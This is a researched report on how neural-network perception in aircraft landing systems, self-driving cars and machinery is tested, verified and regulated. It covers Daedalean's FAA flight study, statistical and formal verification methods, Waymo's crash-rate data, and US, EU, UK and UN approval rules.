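On 31 March 2021, FAA staff in Florida watched a neural network guide approaches to runways, some of which were not in its training data. The system came from Daedalean, a Swiss company that had already worked with EASA on learning assurance. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) describe the year-long study in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*. They worked for Daedalean, so the report is largely the developer's assessment of its own product. The FAA published it with a notice that it is not policy.

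The system used one camera under the wing of a Cessna 182 and worked in four steps:

1. A network looked for runways in the full image of 12 megapixels.
2. A second network took a crop of 128 by 128 pixels around the chosen runway and estimated six numbers, such as the angle between the runway's edges.
3. Conventional software combined these numbers with the runway's width, from a database, to calculate the aircraft's pose.
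4. A filter smoothed the results over time and estimated their uncertainty.

The team designed it for daylight, visibility of at least four kilometres, and distances of 0.3 to 2 nautical miles from the runway. It gave guidance only, and a pilot flew the aircraft.

Balduzzi and colleagues report 18 approaches over two flights. On the first, to a runway in the training data, the system engaged at 1.9 nautical miles and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track for most of the approach. At Vero Beach, which was not in the training data, it worked well on two of the four approaches to one runway. On the other two, it detected several runways, including a parallel one, and could not determine which was correct. Its uncertainty estimate was very high, so it gave no guidance. It worked well on all the approaches to a second Vero Beach runway, despite severe glare.

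Between airports, the system also briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. On one runway it underestimated distance and height because the runway width in its database was slightly wrong. FAA pilots reported that in the evening they could see a runway that the system did not detect, although the final landing was in light well below the system's design limits. The component meant to reject unfamiliar images was switched off because it was unfinished.

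AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), a company press release, emphasises that the system detected a runway it had not been trained on from almost five kilometres away. That is an achievement, but the sample is small. Even 18 perfect approaches would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 15%.

### Errors on unfamiliar runways

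The team's measurements on recorded images are less favorable than the flight results. The table compares three of the second network's outputs on real training images and on runways excluded from training. The *vanishing point* is where the runway's edges would appear to meet. The figures come from partway through training, so a finished network might do better.

| Output | Median error, training images | Median error, excluded runways | 95th percentile, training images | 95th percentile, excluded runways |
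|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the vanishing point | 1.6 pixels | 16.8 pixels | 16.8 pixels | 292.4 pixels |
| Angle between the runway's edges | 0.4° | 1.7° | 1.8° | 6.6° |
| Distance from the vanishing point to the runway's near end | 1.6 pixels | 17.3 pixels | 18.3 pixels | 312.5 pixels |

The network also estimated its own uncertainty. If those estimates were right and the errors followed a normal distribution, about 68% of errors would fall within one estimated standard deviation. For these three outputs, 73% to 78% did on the training images, but only 22% to 27% did on the excluded runways. The network was therefore most overconfident where it was least accurate, which is a serious problem for any monitor that relies on those estimates.

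Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some features of the training runways. They suggest collecting data from more runways, simplifying the network or varying the training images more.

### What did the study show about the W-shaped process?

The W-shaped process came out of Daedalean's first project with EASA, which ended in 2020 and used the landing system as its example. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on the second project, which used a system that detects other aircraft. The FAA study applied the process to a working product and tested that product in flight.

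The process was good at exposing weaknesses, such as the poor results on excluded runways. Most of the worst errors involved very distant runways, very close ones or mistakes in the human labels, including one case where the network was right. The team also blurred parts of each image and found that the output depended mainly on the runway's corners and edges and on the horizon, as it should.

The team also divided three operating conditions into ten ranges each, and found images for about 700 of the 1,000 combinations. The other 300 or so were flight situations too dangerous to photograph easily. This is a problem for a safety argument, because a pilot may need guidance most in those situations.

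However, the team did not collect the independent test set that the process requires and used its validation images instead. The study therefore shows that engineers can follow most of the process, but not that the result would satisfy a regulator.

### How tight are the statistical guarantees?

The EASA and Daedalean reports propose generalisation bounds to make up for the missing specification. Bounds derived from learning theory can be extremely loose. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one for ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, that guaranteed just over 5% accuracy for a network that scored 65% on validation images. They recommend using such bounds to check for overfitting and relying on test data for the guarantee.

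Their example of a test-based bound measures each error as a multiple of the network's stated uncertainty. If these multiples follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average over n independent images is within

5.76 × σ / √n

of the true average, except with a probability of about one in 100 million. The team assumed σ was at most 5 and imagined a test set of a million images, which gives a margin of 0.029. For the horizontal position of the vanishing point, the measured average of 0.284 would put the true one between 0.255 and 0.313. Collecting the images would take 46 hours of flight at six frames a second, and 20 people would need about six weeks to label them.

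The tight margin depends on treating consecutive frames as independent, which they are not. If errors persisted for about two seconds, a million frames would provide only as much information as about 83,000 independent ones, and the margin would grow to 0.1. The team also left out one runway whose errors were biased. In addition, the bound limits the average error, while accidents come from rare large errors. The errors in the team's plots departed from the normal distribution mostly at the extremes, where a safety assessment needs the distribution to be right.

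### What happened to Daedalean's products?

Daedalean tried to certify its traffic detector, PilotEye, before the landing system. Developed with the US avionics company Avidyne, PilotEye uses cameras and a neural network to warn pilots of aircraft, birds and other hazards. AIN (2022), an aviation news outlet, reported that Avidyne had applied to the FAA the previous December, with parallel certification by EASA, and hoped to finish in 2023. Warwick later reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that certification was expected at the end of 2024 or in early 2025.

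By 2025 PilotEye had passed two of the four audits in the software approval process, and the third was due to begin that summer, according to AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*. There is no clear sign that either regulator has certified it since.

Destinus, a Dutch maker of uncrewed aircraft, has bought Daedalean for about $225 million. Aerospace Testing International reported in January 2026 that civil work would continue alongside military uses such as navigation without satellites. Daedalean's former chief executive now runs Destinus's military programmes, so civil certification may no longer be the company's main priority.

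### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Some researchers train a second network to imitate the camera. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applies this to autonomous taxiing, a test problem often called TaxiNet, in which a network uses camera images to keep an aircraft near the centreline. The general method works as follows:

1. Researchers train a generator G to produce an image from the aircraft's offset p from the centreline, its heading θ, and a few extra numbers z that stand for other variation in the scene.
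2. They connect G to the controller f. The combined network, f(G(p, θ, z)), has a handful of inputs instead of thousands.
3. They divide the offsets and headings into small cells. For each cell, a verifier calculates every steering command the controller could give for any permitted z.
4. They work out which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeat this to see whether it could ever leave the safe area.

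"Stay on the pavement" can be specified in terms of p rather than pixels, which removes the specification problem. The remaining difficulty is that over-approximations compound from step to step, as they do in all closed-loop proofs.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduces this by joining the generator, the controller and the aircraft's motion into one network and analysing two steps together. In one test, the aircraft started anywhere within nine metres of the centreline and ten degrees of the right heading, and the researchers used coarser cells than usual. The earlier method and a one-step version of the new method could not prove the aircraft safe at three seconds, but the two-step version could. In another test, with a less thoroughly trained controller, the earlier method failed at 15 seconds and both new versions succeeded. One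 of the controllers they studied takes colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and Daedalean's camera records 12,000 times as many pixels.

These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. If its training images contained no standing water or skid marks, it will probably never produce them, so the proof will not cover them. A developer could collect new photographs and measure how many of them the generator can closely match. The proof would also have to allow for the remaining difference between each photograph and the closest generated image.

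### Replacing the camera with geometry

Runway markings have standard shapes, so engineers can calculate how they will look to a camera instead of training a network to draw them. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) build a camera model from the known shape of a flat object, such as a road sign or a runway marking, and the camera's focal length and resolution. The model projects the object's corners onto the sensor and works out which pixels fall inside the shape to produce a black-and-white image. They then use the model to train a network that estimates the camera's pose with a guaranteed maximum error, even for poses not in the training data.

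The accuracy of a position estimate depends on how much the image can reveal. For example, to a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a runway 30 metres wide appears 30 pixels wide from 1,000 metres and 29 pixels wide from 1,034 metres. A network that had only the width in whole pixels could not determine the aircraft's distance more precisely than to within about 34 metres. Santa Cruz and colleagues therefore require that any two poses that produce the same image lie within a set distance of each other. A symmetrical object can break this rule because it may look identical from two directions, so in such cases they exclude the ambiguous orientations.

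The guarantee also requires that the whole object be in view, that the pose lie within a defined region, and that the real image differ from the calculated one by only a limited number of pixels. The researchers extend the method to scenes with other objects by first proving that a detector can find the target. In experiments with a traffic sign and an event camera, which records changes in brightness, the errors stayed within the certified bound.

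This is the most convincing replacement for the camera because it does not require trusting a learned generator. But it treats fog, glare and worn paint as pixel noise, and the guarantee does not hold when there is too much noise.

### Proving safety for a limited perception error

A developer can also leave the images out of the proof. The developer assumes that the perception error stays within a limit, proves that the aircraft is safe if it does, and estimates from data how often the assumption holds.

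In an invented taxiing example, the aircraft must stay within ten metres of the centreline. Every second, the controller removes a fifth of the offset it measures, and wind can push the aircraft up to 1.2 metres sideways. If p is the true offset and e the measurement error, the next offset is

p′ = p − 0.2(p + e) + wind.

At the edge of the safe area, the worst case is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × |e| + 1.2. This is at most ten metres as long as the error |e| is at most four metres. Within that error limit, an aircraft that starts in the safe area never leaves it, whatever kind of network supplies the measurement.

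The developer still needs evidence that images meet the four-metre limit. If 299 independent test images all meet it, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that at least 99% of images do. But a two-minute taxi run uses 120 images, and if each had an independent 1% chance of breaking the limit, all 120 would meet it in only 30% of runs. The aircraft might still be safe in the other runs, but the proof would not cover them. To claim that the limit holds throughout 99.9% of runs, the developer would need about 360,000 independent images without a failure. Testing 2,995 complete runs without a failure would support the same claim without assuming that errors within a run are independent.

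Santa Cruz and colleagues criticise control methods of this kind for assuming an error bound instead of deriving one. They also note that *perception contracts*, which set testable limits on a perception component's errors, give only probabilistic guarantees. The criticism is fair, but the approach gives the perception team an exact accuracy requirement for the network, which EASA's objectives do not.

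### Can a monitor check the assumptions in flight?

Recent work on landing systems focuses more on detecting bad estimates than on proving they can't occur. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) combines calibrated uncertainty estimates with a check adapted from GPS receivers, which compare redundant signals and reject any that disagree. Four runway corners supply eight coordinates, but the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation) has only six unknowns, so a monitor can use the extra information to test whether the corners fit any single pose.

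Such a check catches one misplaced corner but not a consistent mistake. If the network locates all four corners of the wrong parallel runway, they will still fit together. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* therefore proposes monitoring the features that the network computes between the image and its answer. This monitoring might reveal an unfamiliar scene earlier, but the developer would still need test data to show how often it works.

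Good data for vision-only landing are scarce. *LARD 2.0* finds that such landing is technically feasible, but that studies typically rely on proprietary images or a single simulator and rarely describe their operational design domain in detail. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge whether a reported error rate would hold at another airport.

### Which part of the claim remains statistical?

| Method | What it proves | What the developer must estimate from data |
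|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | The output is stable around each chosen image | How well the chosen images represent real approaches |
| Semantic changes | The output is stable for every amount of a modelled change to each chosen image | The same, and how closely the model matches real fog or glare |
| Image generator | The aircraft stays safe if the camera sees only images the generator can produce | How often real images fall outside that range |
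| Geometric model | The pose error stays within a limit if the image is clean enough | How often real images are too noisy |
| Limited perception error | The aircraft stays safe if the error stays within a limit | How often the error exceeds the limit |

The last three methods reduce the question about images to how often one defined event occurs. Engineers can use that frequency in a safety assessment, which makes it more useful than a general accuracy score. The frequency still has to be low enough, and testing alone can't show that it is at levels A and B. Independent sensors would help, but the level A argument in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* depends on three cameras that could all fail in the same fog.

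## How are self-driving cars and AI-controlled machines approved?

Waymo sells rides in thousands of driverless cars. Neural networks help these cars recognise pedestrians, signs and other vehicles, and a mistake can kill someone. In an airliner, a function whose failure was this dangerous would have assurance level A or B. EASA excludes machine-learned components from those levels, and the FAA has no accepted method for assuring them.

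Carmakers work under different rules from aircraft makers, and they have not solved the problems that keep learned components out of aircraft. US law lets a company put a car on the road without a regulator's approval, and there is no federal standard for how well a car drives itself. Regulators that do approve automated cars in advance compare them with human drivers, who have far more accidents than airliners do. A car can also usually slow down and stop when its software can't handle a situation, which an aircraft in flight can't do.

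### Self-certification in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. Automakers certify their own vehicles against these standards, and NHTSA investigates if a certified vehicle appears not to comply. By contrast, the FAA itself determines whether an aircraft type complies before it enters service.

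None of the federal standards tests driving ability, so a driverless car can satisfy all of them without any federal official having checked whether it stops for a school bus. In the regulatory agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's website, NHTSA acknowledges that there is no uniform way to assess the safety of automated driving and that companies face laws that differ from state to state.

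Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla put a small number into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an audit the next day to find out whether Tesla certified the car by deciding that some federal standards don't apply to automated vehicles.

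Tesla could have asked for an exemption instead, but exemptions limit production. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox may build at most 2,500 vehicles a year under its exemption, while Tesla wants to build millions of Cybercabs. Zoox also tried to certify its own vehicle without an exemption in 2022. The number of Cybercabs Tesla can sell could depend on the audit, but the audit concerns the cars' equipment and would reveal little about how well they drive.

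NHTSA is rewriting the equipment rules. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* describes research on how 81 existing standards apply to new designs such as automated vehicles. The agency has since started eight rulemakings on subjects including brake pedals, windscreen wipers and mirrors. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency proposed equipment specifications, including cyan lights, for cars that only a computer can drive.

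The agency has also begun work on how to test driving ability. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports an interview in which NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. Morrison wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle passes, and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. The agenda planned only a first request for comments for October 2026, so these tests are probably years away.

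### Recalls and crash reports

Until then, NHTSA relies mainly on finding and correcting problems once vehicles are on the road. In June 2026 Waymo recalled most of its US fleet because some cars had driven past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 such cases. Waymo suspended its freeway service.

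The company had still not solved the problem five months later. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that Waymo issued a recall in November after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. Waymo's filing contained no final fix, so the cars were staying off freeways.

A recall works well for software because the manufacturer can correct every car at once. A single fault is serious because thousands of cars run the same program and will make the same mistake at the same kind of ramp. But NHTSA can order a correction only after a car has met the fault in traffic and exposed the public to it. Airline passengers would not accept this way of finding faults in a plane's navigation software.

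Stopping is not always a safe fallback either. In July, Morrison told companies to fix cars that get in the way of emergency crews, who don't bring extra people to move them. Waymo's cars had also repeatedly failed to slow down or stop for school buses.

This system depends on good data from the road. Companies must report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance, and in 2026 NHTSA asked to renew the requirement for three years in a lighter form. The agency says the new version focuses on safety-critical information. In a June letter to Morrison, Senator Markey's office (2026) argued that the data already had "dangerous gaps". The office cited a Reuters investigation into Tesla's claims that its Full Self-Driving system, which a driver has to supervise, is far safer than human driving, and called the analysis behind those claims weak and misleading. Reducing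 the reports would make such claims harder for outsiders to check.

### Type approval in the European Union

An EU manufacturer needs *type approval* before it sells a new kind of car. An authority in one member state examines the design and has it tested, and the other member states accept the result. This process is much closer to aircraft certification than the US system is.

The EU adopted specific rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022. According to their text on EUR-Lex, the systems are too complex to assess with performance tests alone, so the manufacturer also has to provide documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk to vehicle occupants and other road users. As first adopted, the rules applied only to small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 of one type a year.

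An annex gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for existing vehicles, but a manufacturer may justify a different measure. The figure is close to aviation's overall accident goal, but that goal counts accidents rather than deaths, and a single airliner accident can kill hundreds of people.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements reach carmakers indirectly, through type approval, much as they reach aircraft manufacturers through aviation rules.

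### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally on the roads and in the circumstances its manufacturer specifies. Those roads and circumstances are in effect an operational design domain with legal force.

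The Act also requires each authorised vehicle to have an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which remains responsible for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is in control, but must take over when the system issues a valid request. A service without such a person needs a licensed operator.

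Most of this depends on secondary legislation. In 2025 the government planned to allow commercial trials with no safety driver from spring 2026, under an early permit scheme, and to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. British companies therefore know the legal standard, but the evidence they need to meet it is still being worked out.

### Did the UN vote settle the rules?

The UN forum for vehicle regulations approved its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, after about a decade of work. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US among the supporters. The forum passed two texts because its members belong to two treaties.

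One is a UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, for countries that use type approval and recognise each other's approvals. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) sets a longer timetable for this Regulation. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of 30 July 2026. It was therefore not in force in early December, and will probably take effect at the end of January 2027.

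The other is a Global Technical Regulation under a treaty that the US has also signed. It doesn't bind American carmakers directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start adopting some or all of the text into national law, and must explain in writing if it concludes that it can't. China has already described national rules that build on the draft with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

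Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks. The manufacturer has to show that:

- auditors have examined its safety management, from development to the end of the system's life;
- its test environments, including simulators, are credible;
- a safety case supports its claim that the system poses no unreasonable risk;
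- it will record data in the car, monitor performance and report problems after the launch.

An automated system must also drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft sets no single performance figure.

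Applying that standard takes some interpretation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a UK proposal that manufacturers should explain how they apply it, and that they may use either a reference driver or a description of good behaviour. Suppose the reference driver reacts in 1.2 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), this driver needs

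15 × 1.2 + 15² / (2 × 7) ≈ 34 metres

to stop. If a child runs out 40 metres ahead, an automated car that hits the child fails the comparison. If the child runs out 25 metres ahead, the reference driver would also hit the child, so the car could do so and still pass. A behaviour-based approach might ask whether the car should have slowed down earlier because it was passing a school. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same rule with quite different cars.

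### What do the road-vehicle standards cover?

Engineers use a set of voluntary standards to produce the evidence. ISO 26262 is the closest to aviation's system because it sets the rigour of development according to the danger. Its levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D, where D is the strictest. (ASIL stands for Automotive Safety Integrity Level.)

Aviation assigns a level mainly by how severe a failure would be. Under ISO 26262, engineers also consider how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous and how easily the driver could prevent harm. They rate severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 is the hardest to control. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

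Suppose a fault makes a car drift out of its lane at speed, which is severe (3) and possible on almost every journey (4). If nearly all drivers could easily steer back (1), the total is 8 and the level is B. In a driverless car nobody can steer back (3), so the total is 10 and the level is D. Removing the driver therefore raises the level, much as it rises when a cockpit function goes from advising the pilot to controlling the aircraft.

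The neural network doesn't have to meet the safety level set for the whole function. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026), a paper on processors for cars, describes automated driving as typically combining ASIL D braking and steering with ASIL B perception. ISO 26262 allows developers to split a requirement between independent parts at lower levels, as aviation's ARP4754A does. Showing that two cameras or two networks are independent is as hard in a car as in an aircraft.

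ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a programming error. Its ASIL D target for random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition. A network that works exactly as built but fails to recognise a pedestrian has not malfunctioned in the standard's sense, so the hardware target does not limit how often this happens. Other standards cover this problem, and the table illustrates the work involved by applying each one to the closed freeway ramps.

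| Standard | Subject | Work on the closed ramps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from hardware and software malfunctions | Check that no sensor, chip or program fault could hide a sign | Hazards in a system that works as designed |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a malfunction, including weak perception and foreseeable misuse | Find the arrangements of cones and signs that the car misunderstands | How to show that few unknown hazards remain |
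| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI components in road vehicles | Specify which closures the training and test data must contain, and monitor results in service | How accurate the model must be |
| UL 4600 (2020) | Safety case for a complete autonomous product | Argue that the car handles closures, and track measurements that would disprove this | How safe the product must be |

ISO 21448 makes the biggest difference for learned components. Under this standard, engineers classify driving situations as known or unknown, and as safe or dangerous. They test and redesign the system to reduce the known dangerous situations, and drive or simulate many more miles to discover the unknown ones. A ramp closed with an unusual arrangement of cones might start as unknown and dangerous, become known when a test car drives through it, and become safe after engineers correct the system. The method gives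 developers a good reason to keep looking for dangerous situations but can't prove that they have found them all.

ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to EASA's learning assurance, since it covers requirements for the model, its data, its testing and its monitoring after release. Carmakers have had this document since December 2024, while aviation's ED-324 is still a draft. However, a PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement among countries than a full ISO standard.

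UL 4600 brings the other evidence together in a safety case. It lists many subjects that the case should address, and calls for an independent assessment and *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements that show when part of the safety argument is no longer true. For Waymo, one indicator could be the number of times a car enters a closed road. A single entry would contradict the claim that its cars recognise closures, even if nobody was hurt. These indicators help answer the criticism that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias, but only if the company sets them before problems arise and acts on them.

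None of these standards removes the work of keeping the evidence up to date. Andreasyan and colleagues point out that carmakers update software continuously over the air and have to repeat validation and produce new evidence each time.

### How strong is the crash-rate evidence?

Waymo has published the most detailed comparison of its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon et al., 2025), written by Waymo employees, covers 56.7 million miles that the company's cars drove without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The human rate comes from police crash records and estimates of the distance driven on surface streets in the same areas.

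The team compared 11 types of crash and several degrees of harm, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury-causing crashes with other vehicles at intersections, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less common. For crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, the estimated reduction was 85%, but the interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare.

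These differences are large and very unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison is imperfect. Police never hear about some human crashes, whereas Waymo has to report its own, which would make its cars look worse than they are. But the human figures include drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so beating the average is easier than matching the "competent and careful" driver in the UN and UK rules.

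The study also does not cover freeways. The construction-zone recalls concerned a different part of the operational design domain, and such a fault might cause too few crashes to change the average much. Waymo also updated its software during the study period, so the miles were not all driven by the same version of the system.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so typical drivers would be involved in about 0.7 deaths over Waymo's 56.7 million miles, and would complete that distance without a death about half the time. Even a record of no deaths would therefore have been little evidence of how often Waymo's cars have fatal crashes.

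At an average of 20 miles an hour, 56.7 million miles takes about 2.8 million hours, a thousandth of the driving time needed to demonstrate a level A failure rate. The next table shows how long a fleet of 3,800 cars, each driving 10 hours a day at that speed, would take to support three claims with 95% confidence. These times apply only if no failure occurs and the software never changes.

| Claim | Hours needed | Time for the fleet |
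|---|---|---|
| No more deaths per mile than on US roads today | 12.5 million | 11 months |
| At most one death per 10 million hours, the EU's indicative figure | 30 million | 2.2 years |
| At most one catastrophic failure per billion hours, aviation's limit | 3 billion | 216 years |

A robotaxi company can realistically collect enough data for the first two claims, because the target for road vehicles is lower and fleets of cheap vehicles accumulate hours quickly. This is probably the most important technical reason why road regulators can rely so heavily on operating experience. In practice, a large fleet will be involved in some deaths, many caused by other drivers, and will then need more data. The company also has to put the cars on public roads before it has the evidence, so early approval still depends on simulation, test tracks and human safety drivers.

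### Machinery and the Digital Omnibus

Factory robots, forklifts and construction machines can also kill people, and the EU changed its plans for regulating them in 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI-based safety components of products among the high-risk uses of AI. Under the earlier plan, machinery makers would have had to follow the Act's requirements on data, cybersecurity and quality management directly, as well as the Machinery Regulation.

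The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that lawmakers agreed on in May 2026, ended that plan. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) explains that the package took the Machinery Regulation out of Section A of the Act's Annex I. AI safety components in machinery are therefore no longer directly subject to the high-risk requirements. The Commission has until August 2028 to add corresponding health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a *delegated act*, which lets it supplement the regulation without redrafting it.

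The new arrangement resembles the one for aircraft and cars, except in its timing. EASA worked on guidance for years before proposing aviation rules, while machinery makers don't yet know what the delegated act will require.

Until the Commission acts, manufacturers follow machinery law. The Machinery Regulation, due to replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027, already contains some rules for learned software. An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A system with such behaviour must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and software-based safety systems must keep data on their safety decisions for a year.

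It is unclear which systems the term "self-evolving" covers. It plainly includes a network that keeps learning in the factory, but one that the manufacturer freezes after training arguably doesn't evolve, even though its behaviour came from data. Aviation regulators distinguish the two cases and still ask for special evidence about frozen networks, which are by far the more common kind in safety equipment.

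Ståhl and Romani write for the European Trade Union Confederation, which opposes the change. They describe a forklift with an AI system that should brake before it hits someone. The system doesn't recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the sensor, the training data or the model caused the failure. The unions fear that the delegated act will weaken the AI Act's protections, and that lawmakers might later narrow the definition of a safety component until it excludes braking systems like this one.

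The unions accept that manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime. But they object that a standard explains how to meet a legal requirement and can't create one, so a manufacturer that ignores the standard on training data may not be breaking any law. They want the Commission to publish a timetable and finish well before 2028.

Supporters of the change wanted to avoid duplication between the two regulations, and parts of the machinery industry lobbied for it as a way to make European companies more competitive. Without it, a forklift maker would have had to show that one braking system satisfied two laws with different definitions and required documents. Ståhl and Romani reply that the AI Act already contained ways to prevent duplicate paperwork.

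The case for one set of rules is reasonable, since people who assess forklifts know more about forklift accidents than a general AI regulator would. The unions have a stronger argument about the gap, because lawmakers removed the old requirements before anyone had written the new ones, and a manufacturer designing a forklift today has to guess what will be required in 2028. No existing protection has disappeared, since the AI Act's original timetable would not have applied the old requirements to machinery until August 2027.

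### What counts as evidence on the road but not in the air?

The biggest difference between approving self-driving cars and approving aircraft is that the cars can be judged against human drivers. A robotaxi company can argue that its cars should operate because they injure fewer people than human drivers do, even though the cars sometimes make mistakes that no careful driver would. Aviation's § 25.1309 instead sets a fixed limit for each failure condition, although EASA's proposed net safety benefit would introduce a little of the road approach.

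Under the UN regulation, a safety case will also be central to approval, a role it does not yet have for learned components in aviation. Road authorities can be more flexible partly because injuries and near misses will reveal a flawed safety case within months, and the manufacturer can then change the software or withdraw the cars. In an airliner, the first sign of a similar mistake could be a crash that kills hundreds of people.

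Machinery makers have an advantage over both because they can often put a robot behind a fence that cuts its power when someone opens the gate, so the safety of people nearby doesn't depend on a network. The evidence is much harder to produce when the network itself is the safety component, as in the forklift.

Formal verification has only a small recognised role in these sectors. ISO 26262 recommends it as one way to check conventional software units at ASIL C and D, but developers can choose other methods. Andreasyan and colleagues think proofs about processors could be useful, for example to show that one program can't interfere with another. Neither source gives carmakers a recognised way to use a proof about a neural network.

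Researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a way to prove things about driving decisions instead. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua define a safe following distance as

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2c,

where v is the car's speed, w is the speed of the vehicle in front, and ρ is the car's response time. The car might accelerate at up to a before it responds and then brakes at b or harder, while the vehicle in front brakes at no more than c. If both travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and c = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is about 40 metres. A car that keeps this distance and brakes as promised can't run into the vehicle in front, whatever software chose its speed.

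A conventional program can check the rule many times a second and so act as a runtime monitor for a learned driving system. The proof assumes that the car has seen the other vehicle and measured its distance correctly. The proof would not have helped at the closed ramps if the cars failed to understand the signs. A manufacturer could include such a proof in a safety case under the UN regulation or UL 4600, along with test data on how often the perception system is wrong, but no road or machinery regulator requires such a proof.
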